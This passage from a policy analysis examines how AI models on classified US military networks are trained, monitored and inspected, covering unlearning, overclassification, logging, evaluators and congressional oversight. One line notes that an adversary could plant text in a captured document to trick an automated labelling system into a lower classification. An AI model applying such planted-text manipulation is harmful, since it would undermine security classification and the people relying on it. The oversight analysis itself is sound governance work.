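Methods for making a model forget do not reliably solve this. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models then regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the other facts, so most of the information had only been hidden. The safe remedy is to withdraw the model and train it again from a clean copy of the base model. An agency that kept the training in a separate add-on file would have to replace only that file.

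Overclassification can give a trained model a higher classification than its data warrants. If one in 10,000 reports is wrongly marked Top Secret and engineers follow the markings, a model trained on 50,000 reports will almost certainly be classified Top Secret. Engineers can avoid this by leaving out everything marked Top Secret, but they would lose some useful reports. Officials may instead decide that the markings are unreliable and start making exceptions, which would weaken the guarantee that the markings are meant to provide.

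An automated labeling system may make the same mistake on every document of a certain type, instead of the varied mistakes that hundreds of officials make. If it learned from officials' past decisions, it could also learn to overclassify as they did. A uniform error is easier to correct once found, but until then it affects every office that uses the system. An adversary could also plant text in a captured document to make the system give it a lower label.

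A good pilot would have experienced officials label a random sample of documents without seeing ACME's answers, and would count labels that are too low separately from those that are too high. Even if a sample of 3,000 pages contained no serious errors, the backlog could still have an error rate of nearly one in 1,000, or about 140,000 mislabelled pages. Labels with that error rate may be acceptable for a retrieval system, where officials can correct them one at a time, but they are a poor basis for choosing a model's training data.

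## 2024 to 2026: who can inspect an AI system on a classified network

When the Air Force tests its classification software, it will be checking its own department's work. Most checks on AI inside classified networks are also internal, because the people who can see what a system does usually run it, use it or answer to the same commander as those who do. Anyone else needs a clearance, a need to know and someone inside who will show them the records.

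### One wrong name

Suppose an analyst asks a model on SIPRNet to summarise 12 reports about an arms depot. The reports mention a militia's supplier and a customs clerk whose names translators spelled the same way in Latin letters. The model treats them as one man, and its summary puts the clerk at the depot.

The analyst is the first person who could notice the mistake. If she opens the report that the summary cites, she will find the name there, so the citation will appear to support the sentence. To catch the mistake, she would have to compare two reports or already know one of the men. A monitor like Claude Gov's, which scores prompts for risk, would not help because her request was harmless.

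She pastes the sentence into a briefing. Unless her command requires staff to label model-written text, later readers cannot tell where the sentence came from, and other offices may repeat it as fact.

Evidence of how a model was used is in the platform's log, if the platform keeps one. In a rented cloud, the Pentagon owns the questions and answers, but not necessarily the usage records. To read the log, a person needs a Secret clearance, an account with access to it and a reason to look. The platform's administrators have the clearance and the access, but they mainly look for intrusions and misuse.

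Months later, a colleague who knows the clerk spots the mistake. She will probably just correct the briefing. The supplier would learn of the error only if she also reported it as a fault in the model, and an official then removed the classified information and passed the report on. Anthropic could not have found the error in the log on its own. OpenAI's cleared staff might have found it under the company's February 2026 agreement, but probably only if a filter had flagged the prompt.

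Some invented numbers show how little gets through. If people notice 30 per cent of such errors, report a fifth of those, still have the log for half of the reported ones and get a quarter of those cleared for release, the supplier learns of

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0075,

or seven or eight errors in every 1,000. The positive feedback that Anthropic reported to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is therefore compatible with a fair number of mistakes.

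### Commanders, testers and inspectors

A commander can order staff to produce a log but must first suspect an error, which is difficult at the pace of a large air campaign. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in China that relies mostly on Western news reports, cites Cameron Stanley as saying that US forces used Maven Smart System in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. That is about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. No single commander could have retraced the reasoning behind every target, although many teams worked at once and each target may have had hours of attention. The figure also does not show how many targets a model suggested.

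The same analysis discusses an explosion at a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, which killed at least 165 people. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the United States had "very likely" carried out the strike. No public evidence shows that Maven or a language model played any part, and the Fudan analysis does not claim that one did. To find out, an investigator would need to know what information the target was based on, how old that information was, whether software affected the target's priority, and how long a person spent checking it. Logs would contain most of this if they were kept.

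The Pentagon's AI office probably sees more than any other overseer, because it buys the models, runs GenAI.mil and can obtain test results. But Hegseth also told the office to get new models to users within 30 days, so it has a reason not to find problems that would slow it down.

Congress created a more independent tester in 1983, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. But the office concentrates on major weapons programmes, so it may never test a chatbot that the Pentagon rents as a cloud service. Hegseth cut its staff to fewer than 50 people in 2025.

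The inspector general is better placed to trace the clerk's name, because inspectors can demand records, including classified ones, from any part of the Pentagon. The law lets the defense secretary stop an audit that touches operational plans or intelligence, but the secretary must then explain the decision to Congress. The office's audits of Maven and of security approvals led to corrections, but none measured how often a model was wrong.

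### The rules and their standing

The rules on military and intelligence AI changed a good deal in 2026.

| Rule | What it contains | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum of 2024, with a framework | Banned some uses, extra scrutiny for high-impact ones, minimum practices for managing risk | Trump rescinded the memorandum and "associated guidance" on June 5, 2026 |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, from 2012, revised in 2023 | Testing, legal review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Trump ordered a replacement by September 3, 2026; the Pentagon does not appear to have announced one |
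| Pentagon AI strategy of January 2026 | An "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services; new models within 30 days | The June memorandum does not repeal it |
| National security memorandum of June 2026 | Faster adoption, limits on suppliers' control, accountability of commanders | In force |

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on AI* was an attempt to set common limits for agencies that work in secret. Trump's replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), still forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties "at every level of command". But it leaves the details to a governance policy for national security systems, which should match the civilian rules where appropriate, and a classified annex. Officials had 90 days to write both.

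The privacy and civil liberties group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new text gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights and has no equivalent of the old framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defends the change, calling the 2024 memorandum an outdated document that imposed "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single suppliers. The complaint about single suppliers has some merit, since the Pentagon had only Claude on its classified networks in early 2026, but an agency can list banned uses however many suppliers it has.

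Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the June memorandum alongside a June 2 executive order on AI security and, unlike EPIC, sees a more "custodial" government. Both are probably right, because the government took more interest in who holds powerful models while loosening the written limits on what its own agencies may do with them.

Agencies' own rules can also allow exceptions. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised Department of Homeland Security directive that covers the department's intelligence units and national security systems. The department's chief AI officer may now allow even a prohibited use, as long as the exception is lawful and the officer documents the reasons, which would give an inspector a record to review.

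A review under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* would not have caught the wrong name, because the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design to use. A model that summarises reports is not a weapon, even if an officer later adds the clerk to a list of targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions instead. The CSIS proposal would bring much more software under review, but officials would have to decide where the chain starts, and a summary written weeks before a strike might still fall outside it.

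The gap matters more because the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive does not cover the uses that are publicly known.

### Congress and the courts

Members of Congress can receive classified information without a clearance, though their staff need one. What members see depends largely on the Pentagon. They can question officials, withhold money and, if a majority agrees, issue subpoenas, but they do not have accounts on the systems.

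By the time of a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2026, the administration had asked to increase the budget of a Pentagon autonomy group from $225 million to $55 billion, according to the Fudan analysis. At the hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said the Pentagon's policies were probably lagging behind, and Emil Michael agreed that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". The senators did not get an error rate for any system.

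Individual members of Congress have mostly written letters. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth in an open letter how he would protect troops and allies if a new Directive 3000.09 shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). He set a deadline of June 26, three weeks after Trump ordered the rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) gives details of the letter. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on the June memorandum, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked for a staff briefing on a Pentagon steering committee that studies the future of AI. The Institute for Law & AI argues that sustained interest from even one or a few members can keep such a body a high priority for the Pentagon. That seems plausible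 for a committee that owes Congress a report, but one senator would find it much harder to keep track of a model that changes every few months.

Congress could require access for inspection by law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee added rules on military AI to its annual defence bill in 2026. The House version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon, requiring only that it update its directive. In November it was uncertain whether either would pass. Democrats were about to take control of both chambers and had promised "intense oversight" of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Their committee chairs will be able to call hearings from January 2027.

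Courts see only what the parties bring them, and the customs clerk could hardly sue over a summary he will never read. Anthropic's lawsuit, which grew out of a contract dispute, produced the most detailed public account of how a model gets onto the Pentagon's networks, because a company with money at stake had to explain the arrangement under oath and the government had to answer. Had the two sides stayed on good terms, much of that account would presumably have remained private.

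### AI institutes and outside evaluators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute are government institutes that test advanced AI models. They mostly test models that companies lend them, often before release. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that Trump's June 2 order asks companies to submit models to the government "up to 30 days before" they release them to other trusted partners.

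Such a test can find a dangerous ability in the model itself, but it would not find the mix-up over the clerk, which depends on Secret documents and the platform's standing instructions. Neither institute appears to have published a test of a copy running on a classified network.

In the best-known classified test, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency examined a Claude model in a Top Secret environment in 2024. Anthropic said the following year that the agency had given it a list of warning signs, based on secret knowledge, that its uncleared engineers were allowed to see. The company used the list to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, which it said was 96 per cent accurate in early tests. This work was meant to make a commercial product safer, not to check how the government used it.

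In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. These evaluators could test Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for classified networks, at the company itself, because the weights were there before anyone carried them across the air gap. Testing the model with invented documents would be a good way to look for unwanted refusals, provided the training data included no secrets and the company's contracts allowed it.

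The companies cannot promise access to the installed system, because they do not control the network. An evaluator would need a clearance, which an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor, and then the Pentagon's permission to see the prompts and logs. The British institute's staff would face another barrier as foreign citizens, even if they held British clearances. So the September promises will probably cover only the weights of some government versions, unless the Pentagon makes a promise of its own.

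### What suppliers and reporters find out

A supplier that wants to know how the Pentagon uses its model has to ask, but asking has become risky, and an executive might reasonably decide not to. The Pentagon counted one question from an Anthropic executive against the company. Under the June memorandum, agencies must move to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

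According to the Fudan analysis, Reuters reported in April 2026, citing The Information, that Google had agreed to supply AI for classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Unless Google can see how people use the model, it will have the same trouble finding out whether anyone has used it in these ways.

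Journalists have sometimes learned of uses that suppliers could not see. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Their sources tend to describe dramatic uses, and are unlikely to leak something as minor as a wrong name in a routine summary. Official answers are rare. When asked about reviews under Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on "any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

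### Secrecy and command

The Pentagon has good reasons to limit who can inspect its classified AI systems. A log of questions to an intelligence system shows what the United States knows, what it is looking for and what it has missed. Each additional reader could copy the log, and Manning's leak showed that a security clearance does not prevent this. The June memorandum also argues that trust in the military comes from an unbroken chain of command that runs from voters through civilian leaders to the people who carry out a mission. A company's safety team is outside that chain, is unelected and would not be held accountable for a lost battle. The Fudan analysis raises concerns about the lack of oversight, but accepts that letting companies restrict classified systems would give them control over security decisions without a democratic mandate.

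These are strong reasons to deny suppliers and outsiders control, but weaker reasons to keep anyone outside the chain of command from seeing the records. A commander who is accountable for a model's mistakes has to find out about them, and the officers below may not want to report their own. Secrecy also lets officials avoid embarrassment, which has nothing to do with protecting sources. Michael Horowitz, who formerly ran the Pentagon's policy on emerging capabilities, titled his contribution to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* "Trump’s National Security Memo on AI Is All About Trust". Citizens who cannot see the records have little to rely on besides trust.

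In the appeals court case, opposition to the government extended well beyond civil liberties groups. The docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology, from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, from another group of former national security officials, and from 149 former judges. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity. The briefs show that former military and national security officials were willing to oppose the Pentagon in a dispute over AI during wartime. Because the case was about the supply chain designation, the groups may not agree on who should inspect classified models.

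### Inspection inside the secrecy rules

Better logs should come first, because nobody can investigate an error without a record of it. The Pentagon already applies this principle to AI coding services. A software development instruction in force since September 8, 2026, requires approved services to let designated authorities audit and monitor their use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. The same rule could cover chatbots on SIPRNet and JWICS. The June memorandum provides a justification, because it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it.

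Storing the logs would cost little. If a network handles 50,000 prompts a day and each record takes 100 kilobytes, including the retrieved passages, a year of logs comes to about 1.8 terabytes. But an insider could carry all of it away on one drive. Logs would have to stay in the compartments their contents came from, and opening them would have to require two people and leave a separate record of who did it. The Fudan analysis adds sensible details, such as registering every change to a safety setting and requiring contractors to cooperate with investigations.

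Cleared evaluators could then sample the logs. They might work for the inspector general, the operational test office or a research organisation with cleared staff, but not for the office that chose the model. Each week they could check 300 randomly chosen answers against the source reports. If 1 per cent of answers contained a serious error, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, so finding errors would not depend on a colleague happening to notice them. Weekly samples would usually miss rarer errors, and the checks would take time from experts who are already in demand. Evaluators should therefore take extra samples from answers used in decisions about force.

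The third measure is an incident report that leaves out classified details. The report on the clerk could read: "The model merged two people whose names had the same spelling in translation. A reader found the error after three months. The model cited a real source." An official would omit the names, the country and the date, and the supplier could reproduce the fault with invented people. Trump's June memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include analysis of "unintentional performance degradation", but its orders never use the term, so it creates no duty to report incidents.

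Taken together, such reports could still reveal sensitive information. If 80 reports in one month concerned the same language, a reader could guess where the military was busy. Releasing them in quarterly batches, with the languages grouped, would reduce that risk but slow repairs. ACME might eventually help to strip out the secrets. In his order, Feinberg blames old classification procedures for "dysfunction", Lawrence reported, and slow review would certainly discourage people from writing reports. A person should still read each report before it leaves the network, because a model used to remove secrets could also make mistakes.
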